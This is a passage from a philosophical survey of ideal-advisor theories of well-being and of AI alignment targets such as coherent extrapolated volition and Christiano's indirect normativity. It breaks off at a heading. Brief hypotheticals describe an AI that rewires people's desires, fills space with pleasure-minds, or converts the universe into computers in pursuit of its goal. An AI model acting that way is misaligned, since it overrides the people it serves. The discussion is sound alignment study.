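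1. Under the idealizing conditions, she would care about it for her actual self.
2. Under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about the fact that her idealized self cares about it.

The person doesn't have to want what her advisor wants for her. Lonnie can go on disliking clear liquids, as long as it matters to him that Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them. In a passage Shemmer quotes, Rosati writes that this information must "have pull for you".

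### A blunt woman and her kind advisor

In a review, Norlin (1995) describes one of Rosati's cases, in which a woman freely points out her friends' faults and failures. I'll call her Greta. She tells one friend that his wedding speech dragged and another that her new flat is gloomy. Is Greta's bluntness good for her?

1. On a full-information theory, the answer depends on what a fully informed Greta would want for her.
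2. A fully informed Greta has to understand everything that her bluntness leads to, including how her friends feel.
3. To understand this fully, she has to empathize with them. Reading that a friend was hurt isn't enough.
4. Greta lacks empathy, so her advisor must have an emotional capacity that she doesn't have.
5. The advisor feels the friends' discomfort and wants Greta to be gentler. Greta doesn't feel it, so the advisor's wish may leave her cold.

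Norlin compares Greta to someone who hates chocolate. That person doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

This comparison is unfair to Railton, whose advisor would know that the actual person hates chocolate and would order something else. Greta's advisor also knows what she is like. If it wants her to be gentler because she will otherwise be lonely at 60, and Greta dreads loneliness, then she has reason to care about its advice. She only lacked a fact about her future. Rosati's objection applies when the advisor's reason is the friends' feelings themselves, because the advisor has then come to care about something Greta doesn't, rather than correcting a mistake about how to get what she cares about.

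The third step is also open to question. A good con man may understand how his victims feel and use that against them, so understanding a feeling needn't bring any concern for the person who has it. If that kind of understanding is enough to count as fully informed, an advisor could be fully informed about Greta's friends and still share her indifference. Rosati could reply that the con man understands his victims well enough to predict them but doesn't fully imagine their hurt, which would involve feeling some of it himself. Full imagination does seem to work that way for many people, but it may not for everyone, in which case the objection depends on the psychology of the person being advised.

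In the notation of the first section, let i be a vivid presentation of a friend's evening after one of Greta's remarks. If the system runs U(s₀, i), the simulated Greta learns that he went quiet, but her values don't change. To get the empathetic advisor, the designer must first add a capacity for empathy to s₀, which makes it a different state, s₀*, and then run U(s₀*, i). The designer makes that first change because the theory requires full understanding, not because Greta's own tendencies lead to it. The advice to be gentler therefore comes at least as much from the added empathy as from the facts.

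### Why not leave her character alone?

A designer could refuse to add anything to Greta. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, explains why full-information theorists find it hard to refuse, and credits Rosati with showing how strong the pressure to add something is.

Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so it seems right to correct her belief. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so it seems right to give him the information he lacks. Someone who has never heard an opera may need to hear one, and perhaps get some musical education, before they can want to go. A person who is too shy to do stand-up comedy might love it if they were less shy. All four are missing something that would apparently improve their lives, and each correction looks like a small extension of the one before, but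 the last one changes the person's character.

It also has no neutral standard, since nothing makes a degree of shyness correct in the way that truth makes a belief correct. Noggle might be drawn to a life of meditation after becoming more spiritual and to an MBA after becoming more worldly. Anyone who calls one of these characters ideal has already assumed an answer about what enriches a life. To stay neutral, the theorist has to consult every kind of person that someone could become, which in Noggle's case includes a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi.

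Noggle traces the mistake to a comparison between wanting and believing. Ideal conditions for finding the truth can remove everything particular to the person inquiring, because what is true for one person is true for everybody. But a person's well-being belongs to that person, so if the theorist removes everything particular to Greta, it is no longer clear whose good the advisor is judging.

### An advisor who could be anyone

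The second half of Rosati's paper is about this advisor who has to see things from every side. Norlin explains that choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change what the chooser likes, whereas someone choosing whether to become sympathetic and attentive or remain resolutely obtuse is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them.

Suppose Greta could become either sympathetic or obtuse. To appreciate the sympathetic life, her advisor must be moved by a friend's bad news and glad to spend the evening on the phone about it, but to appreciate the obtuse life, the advisor must find such calls a bore and sleep well after cutting them short. The sympathetic version will think the obtuse life lonely, and the obtuse version will think the sympathetic life exhausting. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be, in Norlin's phrase, "chameleon-like".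 If the advisor is sympathetic or obtuse when choosing, that character has largely settled the verdict in advance. If the advisor is neither, there seems to be no basis left for preferring either life.

Sobel doubted that someone could accurately remember one life from the standpoint of another. Rosati's difficulty would remain even if the memories were perfect, because somebody would still have to prefer one of the remembered lives.

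Noggle rejects the ideal observer but thinks its defenders should judge lives by the strength of its preferences. But people differ in how strongly they feel. Say the sympathetic Greta prefers her own life by 7 points out of 10 and the obtuse Greta prefers hers by 2. The sympathetic life wins, though perhaps only because sympathetic people feel more strongly. A fanatical version of a person could likewise outweigh several mild-mannered ones.

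Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. That seems right, since novelists write convincing characters, both kind and cruel, and still have preferences of their own. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on Rosati's objections, holds that an advisor with enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints. The novelist example is limited, though, because novelists keep their own personalities while they write. They are a model for an advisor with a settled standpoint and a good but partial grasp of other people's.

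More memory may not help with every pair of standpoints either. As part of a puzzle about virtue, Bailey (2021), in *Empathy with vicious perspectives?*, sets out an argument that a fully virtuous person cannot empathize with vicious attitudes. Bailey isn't discussing ideal advisors, but if the argument is sound, a kind advisor's kindness would prevent it from empathizing with cruel attitudes.

Running two copies of Greta, as with Ruth, avoids building a chameleon, but someone still has to choose between the copies' reports, and Rosati thought no advisor could do that.

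### "Not really her"

Rosati, as quoted by Shemmer, imagines a person protesting that the fully informed version of herself is "not really her". If Greta said this of her advisor, she could mean that it is literally somebody else, that it has a different character, or that it has no authority over her, so its wishes give her no reason to do anything. Rosati's argument needs the complaint about authority, which is easy to confuse with the other two.

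An advisor can have authority without being literally the same person, since Greta listens to her doctor. Being the same person isn't enough for authority either. Noggle could conceivably become a neo-Nazi while remaining physically the same individual, a prospect he finds disgusting, and that future man's wishes would carry no weight with him today. Rosati thinks we can grant the ideal self authority, even if it isn't the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" a wider view at all. This helps the designer, because a simulation running on a server is, on most accounts, not literally Greta.

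A different character doesn't remove the advisor's authority either. A man who hates his drinking may trust the judgement of a sober version of himself because he would like to be that man. The difference matters when it stops the advisor from responding to whatever made the person want advice. Suppose Greta asks how to stop losing friends. An empathetic advisor can answer better than she can, partly because of its empathy. But if she asks whether to take a job in another city, and the advisor wants her to turn it down because her colleagues would miss her, it is relying on a concern she doesn't have. The same advisor can therefore have authority over Greta on some questions and not on others.

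Rosati also worries, as Shemmer reports, that becoming fully informed would alter a personality in so many ways that we can't be sure the process hasn't introduced repugnant traits. The advisor might be decent, but Greta couldn't tell. A designer is better placed than Greta because the system can put the simulated advisor into test situations and observe, for example, how it treats a stranger who can do nothing for it. Such tests would catch cruelty more easily than a subtle change in what the advisor finds important.

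### Starting from the person and ending elsewhere

A frozen disposition seems to answer Rosati only in part. The advisor develops from the person's own record by the person's own ways of changing their mind, but even though U starts from Greta, its distant outputs may not keep a standpoint she would recognise.

Suppose each step of a simulation preserves 98% of the previous version's concerns, and lost concerns never return. Every version then shares almost all its concerns with the versions just before and after it, and may approve of the small change it is about to undergo. But after 100 steps, only about 13% of the original concerns remain (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Greta might accept every step if shown each one separately, and still find nothing of herself in the result. Ku later proposed a safeguard against this kind of drift, and Carlsmith imagined an extreme case of it, an idealized self the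 size of a galaxy.

Drift needn't come from the information, either. Shemmer imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information allows but doesn't require. The converted self wants the actual person to convert too, which would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. A designer could look for such cases by running the simulation many times from s₀ with the same facts and small variations in the circumstances. If only half the runs end in conversion, the facts didn't determine the outcome, and the system shouldn't treat conversion as something this person would learn. If nearly all of them do, conversion is at least a stable response to the facts, but the person at s₀ may still reject it.

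The forecasts also get weaker the further a simulation moves from s₀, because the record constrains it less and the result depends more on how the designer wrote U. Noggle doubts there is a definite answer to what one would want after becoming a monk or a neo-Nazi. This is like asking what one would want after a lobotomy, when it isn't clear which parts of one's mind would be left.

A frozen verdict can't drift. If the designer records Greta's judgement that honesty matters more than tact, the system applies a judgement she really made from her own standpoint. But it also preserves any mistake behind that judgement, such as a belief that her friends are secretly grateful for her honesty.

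Recording her more general ends wouldn't fully protect her standpoint either. Noggle describes someone who wants a minor political career. If satisfying any existing desire benefits him, he could benefit by becoming an extreme racist and rising through the ranks of the Ku Klux Klan. He would achieve the end he stated, but he would have become a different person. A designer who freezes ends would still need a rule about how far the system may change the person in pursuing them.

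Two-tier internalism suggests a check designers could build. Before acting on the advisor's wish, the system takes a fresh copy of s₀, puts it in ordinary optimal conditions (calm, rested and given the available facts), tells it what the advisor wants, and records whether it cares. The advice that Lonnie drink clear liquids would pass, but advice from a version of Greta who had drifted a hundred steps might not.

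The check depends heavily on how the system presents the news. Greta may shrug off a bare statement that her informed self wants her to be gentler, but she may take it seriously if she hears that three friends have stopped calling. If the advisor writes the message, it can search for whatever wording persuades her. Noggle adds that people with a deep commitment usually can't be convinced that an ideal version of them would reject it, because to hold a value is to think it really is valuable. If Greta is told that her informed self disapproves of bluntness, she may conclude, sometimes correctly, that the simulation has gone wrong.

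Rosati's requirement concerns the actual person, whereas the system's check uses the recorded Greta. If Greta has a child and becomes more empathetic after the snapshot, the recorded Greta may reject advice that the living Greta would welcome. But a system that needs the living Greta's approval could get it by making her easier to convince.

### Keeping the advisor within reach

Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to theories that take full information to mean everything there is to know about a person's options. Rosati might be able to accept a theory in which full information means everything the person is capable of knowing.

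In a template, this limit would rule out the step from s₀ to s₀*. The system could give the recorded Greta any information, but she would have to take it in with the capacities she has. Her advisor would stay recognisable, and it would know that her remarks hurt people but would not feel their hurt. The limit is less arbitrary than the month in the convent that a more modest information requirement allowed Ruth, since it comes from the person and not from the theorist. However, "capable" can mean several things. Greta may be incapable of empathy this afternoon but capable of it after a year of looking after a sick parent. The template would allow the empathetic advisor again if the designer counts capacities she could develop; otherwise the advisor would keep every blind spot she had on the day of the snapshot.

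Norlin also warns against assuming that people with limited information see things from a personal viewpoint, while people with full information all see things the same way. A theorist can hold that people would still want different things if they all knew everything. For a designer, this means that adding facts to two people's records won't necessarily make them agree, and that a readout can be personal without withholding facts.

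Noggle would place the limit within the person's motives. On this view, a mind is a web in which a few central convictions, projects and values support many peripheral beliefs and desires. The central ones make someone the person they are, and Noggle calls preserving them integrity. Integrity in this sense is psychological, and is separate from the metaphysical question of whether the same individual still exists. Noggle would let us correct the peripheral beliefs and desires freely, because doing so brings people's ordinary wants into line with what matters most to them, but would have us leave the central ones largely intact.

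A designer who followed Noggle would mark the central concerns in s₀ and stop the simulation, or discard its output, if U began to replace them. The marked concerns could differ from a readout based on Lewis, which uses what a person wants to want. When such a higher-order desire conflicts with a central one, Noggle sides with the central one. For example, if Ruth's ambition shapes her whole life and her wish to be rid of it is left over from conversations at her family's table, Noggle would count the ambition over the wish.

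The hard cases are those in which two things at the centre conflict. Rosati supplied one in a reply to an earlier version of Noggle's paper. A man whom Noggle calls Randy has organised his life around the philosophy of Ayn Rand and has memorised *The Virtue of Selfishness*. His family and others find him rude and dogmatic, which puzzles him, and he very much wants to be less isolated. His creed and his wish for friends may both be central, and he can't fully satisfy both, so a rule that protects everything at the centre doesn't help him.

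Noggle answers that Randy is no longer asking only what would make his life go well. Asking what sort of person to be is more like deciding whether to play chess or draughts than like choosing a good move in chess. Randy can still use the values he isn't questioning to decide between the two that he is. An AI system could answer the questions that resemble choosing a move and leave Randy the ones that resemble choosing a game. But Noggle sees no sharp line between the centre and the periphery, so the system would sometimes have to guess which kind of question it was facing.

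Protecting the centre also protects any flaws in it. Noggle accepts that evil people might flourish by satisfying evil desires. That may be true of well-being, but it is an alarming rule for a machine to act on.

### Ideals a person already has

Randy's case suggests that some people already want to be different. According to Beaulieu, Rosati argues that full-information theories can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of their motivational system, so a full-information theory can take them into account.

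The designer would then need to record ideals along with wants. Suppose Greta enjoys being blunt but has always admired her grandmother, who could tell people hard truths without wounding them. A list of Greta's everyday preferences would leave this admiration out. If the snapshot includes it, the empathetic advisor resembles someone Greta hoped to become, so its wish that she be gentler matters to her. This seems the best of the replies for people like her, but it doesn't help if Greta admires no such person and thinks tact is cowardly.

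Beaulieu also argues that the changes from becoming fully informed are beneficial, so they don't deprive the informed self of its authority. But if the informed self judges whether they are beneficial, the argument is circular, and a neo-Nazi would also describe his conversion as an improvement. If Greta judges in advance, she will easily accept some changes, such as a better memory or fewer false beliefs. She may not accept empathy, because she has no experience of it and mainly sees that it would make her worry about people's feelings.

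### Does a good have to move anyone?

In his dissertation, Anton Tupa denies that an advisor has to live the lives it compares. He also argues that idealized versions of a person can meet Rosati's internalist requirement, and that the requirement therefore doesn't refute desire-based theories. Railton's psychological response to the same gap supports this. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care about their advisor's wishes, and later experiments on whose advice people accept are relevant to it.

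If Tupa is right, the designer doesn't have to give up distant idealizations altogether. A good advisor could pass the recognition check, and the system could look for the most informed version of Greta whose wishes still matter to her. There may be several such versions, reached by different routes, and they may disagree.

Some philosophers reject the requirement that Tupa tries to meet. Sarch (2011), in *Internalism about a person's good*, finds that none of five independent arguments Rosati gives for internalism succeeds. Sarch agrees with her that the two-tier version is the best formulation but argues that it is false, because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. For example, suppose pleasure is always good for whoever feels it, and consider an ascetic who despises pleasure, would still despise it if he were calm and informed, and doesn't care what any pleasure-loving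 version of himself would want. This theory implies that a pleasant afternoon is good for him, but two-tier internalism implies that it isn't.

*Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) attacks the intuition behind internalism, which philosophers often express by saying that someone's good has to "fit" or "resonate" with them and can't be "alien" to them. The paper argues that nobody has stated this idea in a way that is explicit, distinct from the subjectivist theories it is meant to support, and incompatible with their rivals. Engineers face a practical version of this problem, because an instruction to choose whatever resonates with Greta doesn't specify anything a system can compute. The two-tier check can at least be programmed, though it may be the wrong test.

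If Sarch is right, a gentler life could be good for Greta even if nothing about it could move her, and a designer who cared only about her well-being could drop the check. But then it is less clear why the designer should build the advisor from Greta. If her good doesn't have to connect with her concerns, an advisor built from someone wiser might judge it just as well. The designer would also need another reason to take her refusal seriously, such as her right to run her own life, because being correct about what is good for her doesn't by itself entitle a system to impose it.

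## 2004 to 2013: Extrapolated volition as a target for machines

Unlike these philosophers, Yudkowsky was trying to build an advisor. In his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), he asked what goal programmers should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. His answer resembles an ideal-advisor theory, although he reached it by asking what it means to help somebody.

### Fred and the two boxes

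Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

So far this is like the glass of bleach example, and a record of Fred's ends would be enough. Yudkowsky then asks what Fred's volition implies about how to program an AI, supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of one. Fred would need years of education and perhaps greater intelligence, and he would have to answer moral questions he can't yet ask. Different lives would produce Freds who write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Still, his present wishes already rule out a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

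Yudkowsky introduces three terms for the difficulties:

- *Spread* is unpredictability in the result. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled if they would reject a banana on getting one and complain if they didn't get one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

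Ines is an example of spread, because which ambition she kept depended on which fact she considered first. Bykvist's woman, who will regret her choice whether she marries or stays single, is an example of muddle. Distance is close to Rosati's worry about an advisor who is "not really her", but distance comes in degrees.

Yudkowsky thinks people who help a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only a short way, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. A machine may extrapolate further, but he suggests trusting our distant selves more when they object than when they give orders. For example, if our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is a good reason to stop people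 destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the paper, he treats such rules as only guesses about what people might choose.

The rule would suit Greta, whose advisor a hundred steps away could warn her without running her life. But some warnings are also orders, since an advisor that forbids her to move to another city is telling her to stay.

### What CEV freezes, and for how long

CEV is what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky pictures a system that models each mind in detail and works out what would happen if that mind were given new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew for fifty years. The models are snapshots of people living today, so CEV starts from frozen dispositions. It doesn't freeze people's current judgments, though. Fred's request for box A, for example, counts only as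 evidence of what he wants.

The person also helps to choose the direction of change. Imagine that Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If the system reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan. This change comes from Fred's own wish, unlike the empathy that Greta's theorist had to add without her asking.

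Such wishes have to be applied in a workable order. To make its model of Fred wiser, the system first has to work out what he would mean by "wise" if he knew more. It can then make the model wiser in that sense and repeat the process. It can't start with what he would mean if he were wiser, because "wiser" has not yet been defined. In Yudkowsky's image, the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self".

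The extrapolation procedure is provisional. Yudkowsky calls it an *initial dynamic*, a program that is meant to find out what program humanity would want and may then rewrite or replace itself. The programmers write the first update rule U but needn't get it exactly right.

Nick Tarleton's 2010 report on CEV presents it as an alternative to programming in a particular moral theory. In a line that crazy88 quotes, Tarleton says the intent is for our volition to "be extrapolated once and acted on", perhaps producing a set of goals for a superintelligent machine. In that case the system uses the frozen dispositions only once. If the output is a fixed set of goals, those goals stay frozen from then on, though they are better informed than any that people could write today, whereas if the output is another extrapolator, revision continues. Yudkowsky hoped that people would eventually vote directly,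 and he wanted the system to leave options open where humanity hasn't yet made up its mind.

With a single run, the result depends heavily on the starting program. Yudkowsky allows that different satisfactory programs might lead to different final ones, and he accepts this if each leads to what he calls a Nice Place to Live. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid disaster, but less satisfactory if the result is supposed to be what these particular people would want, because the programmers' choice of starting program would have partly determined it. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends against giving this goal to the first advanced AI and suggests it for a second.

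### A recommendation to use the philosophers' theories

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, connected this proposal to Brandt, Railton and Lewis. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, literally and throughout the universe. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill space with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If told to satisfy human desires, it might repeat Bob's conversion on a larger scale and rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that could be easier than satisfying the desires they already have.

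Muehlhauser and Helm therefore recommend full-information theories as a promising approach. One of their reasons is that moral progress would stop if programmers wrote today's values into a powerful machine. This applies the case for freezing dispositions instead of verdicts to a whole species. They also hope that extrapolation will make values simpler and more consistent, which would help the programmers. But someone who likes Christmas carols for no deep reason has little to gain from a simpler set of values that leaves out carols.

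The paper also discusses what a snapshot should contain. In one experiment, researchers asked men to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the photograph the man had rejected. Very few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, such as liking the woman's smile when the face they had picked was solemn. A designer who relies on interviews may therefore record invented reasons.

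Muehlhauser and Helm suggest looking in the brain instead. One of its valuation systems plans by predicting what actions will lead to, while another repeats whatever worked before. If the planning system is more consistent, researchers might be able to extract a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) from it and extrapolate from that. But consistency is a weak reason to treat one system's values as the whole person's. A woman who phones her brother every Sunday out of habit may care more about those calls than about anything she plans.

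### From humanity to one person

Muehlhauser took up Sobel's objections in the LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, a version of which appeared in 2013 as a paper by Muehlhauser and Williamson. Their argument has four steps:

1. To work out humanity's CEV, a system may have to work out, at least partly, the extrapolated volition of each person, or *personal CEV*.
2. Personal CEV is similar to an ideal-advisor theory.
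3. Ideal-advisor theories face well-known objections.
4. Those objections may therefore threaten humanity's CEV as well.

The first step holds most clearly for a variant Tarleton described, in which the system finishes extrapolating each person before the extrapolated people negotiate. It is less certain for the original proposal. Yudkowsky suggested that a system might predict a population better than it could predict any individual in it. It might, for example, be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree on something. Pollsters make similar forecasts, but they can ask people what they think now. The system has to predict opinions after changes that nobody has undergone, which seems to require at least a rough model of how individuals revise. For an assistant that serves one person, the first step doesn't matter, since personal CEV is already the whole target.

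Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that personal CEV only has to indicate what someone values, so it can sometimes be wrong, unlike a definition. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* instead uses extrapolated volition to define "right". For each person at each moment, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating that person as they are then. If you imagine taking a pill that makes you want to kill people, killing doesn't become right in the imagined case, because the word still refers to the extrapolation of you as you are now. This works like the rigidified version of Lewis's definition. Sobel's objections apply in full to this view, as they do to any definition of a person's good.

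Muehlhauser and Williamson avoid that problem, but they then need some fact about a person's good for the method to discover, and they don't say what that fact is. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew the result of their preferred method, and many people would probably agree. That is a reason to hear the result, but it doesn't yet give a machine grounds to act on it over someone's objection.

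### A parliament of Ruths

Their preferred method adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament for settling uncertainty between moral theories. The system simulates many versions of Ruth that start from different dates and follow different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on her choices and trade with one another.

Muehlhauser and Williamson think this avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Voting and trading combine the "too many voices" into one decision. The two objections about amnesia no longer apply, because each member lives only one life and so doesn't have to recover memories of several. The fourth objection remains, since members used to a far better existence might still agree that Ruth would be better off dead.

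How well the parliament combines the voices depends on who is in it. Suppose Ruth is considering a year in a convent and a flat near her brother. She can have either, both or neither. The numbers below are invented, and show how much better or worse each version of her thinks her life would be with each option:

| Member | Year in a convent | Flat near her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Ruth | +5 | −1 |
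| Family-minded Ruth | −1 | +5 |
| Trader Ruth | −2 | −2 |

If the members vote on each option separately, both options lose by two votes to one. But if religious Ruth and family-minded Ruth agree to support each other's favourite, both options pass by two votes to one, and each of them is better off by 4 in her own estimation.

Suppose the designer appoints two more members, extrapolated from later dates in Ruth's trading career, who share trader Ruth's opinions. Even if the first two members still trade votes, both options lose by three votes to two. The first two have nothing to offer the traders, who already get what they want on both questions. All five could be accurate extrapolations of Ruth, yet she gets neither the year nor the flat because the designer sampled her trading career more heavily than her other possible lives.

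The parliament does have an advantage over comparing the reports of two copies. Each member compares only her own two numbers, so the designer doesn't need a common scale for all the members. But the designer still has to weigh the voices when deciding how many seats each kind of Ruth should have.

Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane. Excluding the mad members requires a test for madness, and such a test might count religious Ruth as mad if she reports that God speaks to her.

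Another danger comes from the rule for breaking deadlocks. Bostrom's original proposal gave each member an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations failed. Arbital includes a 2023 note in which Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this rule. Suppose there are 100 members. Ninety-nine would produce results worth +1 to one another, and the last would produce something worth −100 to the rest. For an ordinary member, the expected value of a breakdown is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. The ordinary members would rather accept a deal worth nothing to them than risk a breakdown, so the hostile member can demand almost everything. In a parliament of one person's possible selves, that member could be a version who has come to despise her former self.

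Another problem, which Muehlhauser and Williamson concede, is that no member of the parliament can compare her life with all the others, because none has lived them all. Trader Ruth, for example, votes against the convent without ever having spent a day in silence. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this might defeat a definition of value, but that a practical method could still work if the members collectively know enough. In the vote above, though, the members exchange support without learning about one another's lives. A member may also favour whichever life leads to someone like herself, unless the designer finds a way to make her care about the actual Ruth.

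Finally, if a simulation is detailed enough to vote as Ruth would, it might itself be a person, with a claim not to be switched off after the vote. In 2004, Yudkowsky hoped that a system could predict people without creating any, but he worried that this restriction might bias the predictions, perhaps even about which simulations are sentient.

### Yudkowsky's replies to Sobel

In a comment under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model yet offered for the problem of too many voices. He wrote that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. Better hardware would let the designer simulate more Ruths, but it wouldn't settle how many of each kind to seat.

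He also answered the objection that the parliament does not resolve. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they are now, and they feel losses roughly 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Experimenters can use this to lead people into circular preferences. To get coherent advice, a designer therefore has to first convert these judgements into judgements of the outcomes themselves. The advisor who saw Ruth's convent life as a loss of 970 would then see a life worth 30, which is better than one worth 0.

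The advisor then receives an accurate model of the original Ruth, including her ordinary reactions. It can predict that a modest improvement would delight her, even if that improvement would mean nothing to the advisor. This is Railton's two-model arrangement, with the distortion removed from the model that gives the advice.

The reply deals with much of Sobel's fourth objection, but the designer still has to choose how to do the conversion. If Ruth would pay £3 for a mug but would want £7 to give it up once she owned it, her behaviour supports both prices, and the designer has to pick one or find a rule for combining them. The conversion also can't help if the advisor's values have changed. An advisor that has come to believe a life without higher mathematics is worthless will think so whether or not it compares Ruth's life with its own.

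Yudkowsky's most interesting reply is to the premise that somebody has to live a life to judge it properly. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want a system to treat that predictable craving as a reason to give him heroin now. The system should know about the craving but judge it by his present values, including those about having new desires fulfilled. An advisor of this kind studies a model of each life without living any of them, so it needs no amnesia. It would likewise treat the converted Bob's love of conspiracy videos as a fact about one possible future and give it no weight of its own.

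The advisor has to care about Ruth's conscious experiences without having any itself, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no good account of how it could.

### A frozen verdict after all?

Suppose the snapshot s₀ records a man before he has tried heroin, and sₕ is the addict he would become. A readout from sₕ would show that he wants heroin. In Yudkowsky's reply, the system asks the man at s₀ what he thinks of a life that includes becoming sₕ. If his values at s₀ never pass through U, the system is using frozen values to judge accurate forecasts.

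Whether it has to work that way depends on what the person's present values are used to judge. If they are used to judge the person who results, Ruth at 22 may dislike the thought of becoming religious as much as the thought of becoming an addict, and the system would rule out both. The slaveholder of 1800 may well refuse to become a man who would free his slaves. His verdict on slavery is then frozen again, and the best argument for freezing dispositions no longer holds.

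This reading also fits badly with what Yudkowsky argued in 2004. He considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it before the machine went ahead. He hesitated because Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, and he asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

The designer could instead use the person's present values to judge how a change comes about. The slaveholder might accept in general that he should change his mind when he learns facts or hears good arguments, but not when someone drugs him. LessWrong describes a standard of this kind, in which the extrapolation includes the person's own conditions for telling valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a spiral pattern that hacks the brain. The designer then freezes the person's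 judgment about which methods of revision are acceptable, while the person's other values can still change.

This seems the better reading, and it keeps most of what makes a frozen disposition useful. It also rules out any process of change that the person wouldn't have approved beforehand, even if it would lead to good values. Some processes are hard to classify, such as thirty years of near silence, which is neither an argument nor a drug. The designer could let the standards develop too, with each wiser version of the person choosing the next definition of wisdom. Then only the starting point would stay fixed, and a later version could approve of heroin.

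### Why not ask what she dreams?

A later critic of CEV raised a more basic question about the readout. An extrapolated Ruth has dreams as well as desires, and both come from the same mind. Hardly anyone would let a powerful machine act on her dreams, so a designer should be able to explain why her desires are a good guide and her dreams aren't. Yudkowsky's proposal suggests an answer, because it extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated, and Ruth would presumably want the system to consult her considered wishes. This answer is sensible, but it relies on one of her wishes to show that wishes are the right thing to consult.

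The critic also asks how much of a person the snapshot has to contain. A very simple language model built from someone's tweets might store only how often each word follows another. No extrapolation could make it wise, because it leaves out whatever allows the person to grow wiser. A large language model trained on the same tweets would capture more, but nobody knows whether it would capture enough.

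The result also depends on the simulated surroundings. Researchers who believed in astrology would adjust their simulated world until the planets governed people's lives, and anyone who grew up there would reasonably conclude that astrology was true. Similarly, a designer who thinks religious experience is an illusion might build a simulated convent where Ruth finds nothing, then report that an informed Ruth would have no interest in convents.

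Builders might leave these decisions to an AI. Arbital suggests that they might first need a system that does what they know they mean, which they could then tell to carry out CEV. The critic replies that such a system would look for the meaning in the builders' thinking, and the builders have no clear idea of what becoming wiser involves. This objection is strong against handing over the whole problem but weaker against handing over parts of it, because people can recognise some improvements, such as a corrected mistake in arithmetic, without a theory of wisdom.

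Yudkowsky had already granted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The first program has to work well enough to answer very hard questions before it can improve itself. His paper describes what that program should aim at but not how to write it. Paul Christiano began working on a more exact starting point in 2012.

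## 2012 to 2021: Christiano's and Ku's specifications of a frozen person

The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, tried in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) to define a goal for an AI precisely enough that someone could in principle write it as a program. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what to value, instead of giving it the values directly. Christiano didn't think his definition was adequate for controlling an AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

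### A room with a very good computer

The definition has three steps:

1. Record how a person responds to many inputs, and take the simplest model that fits the record.
2. Place that model in an imagined setting with ample time and enormous computing power.
3. Let utility, the score that the AI tries to raise, be whatever the person in that setting finally decides it is.

Suppose the person is Ruth at 22. The imagined Ruth sits in a comfortable room with a computer that finishes any calculation instantly. She can study moral philosophy, write programs and simulate the effects of different policies. After perhaps centuries, she types in a formula for scoring events in the real world, and the actual AI tries to get the highest score. The approach is attractive because designers who are short of time can leave the philosophy to her.

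In the first section's notation, the model is s₀ and the formula is the readout. Ruth picks her own inputs, so nobody has to write the presentation rule that Brandt's test lacked. She might still have reached a different formula by reading the same books in another order, but she chooses the order herself.

Nobody has to build the room, either. The AI receives a description of a calculation and treats its result as the goal. It can reason about the result without carrying out the calculation, much as we can be confident, without watching the game, that a strong chess program would beat a beginner. Some early readers worried that if reasoning weren't enough, the AI might turn much of the universe into computers to find the answer.

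### Which program is Ruth?

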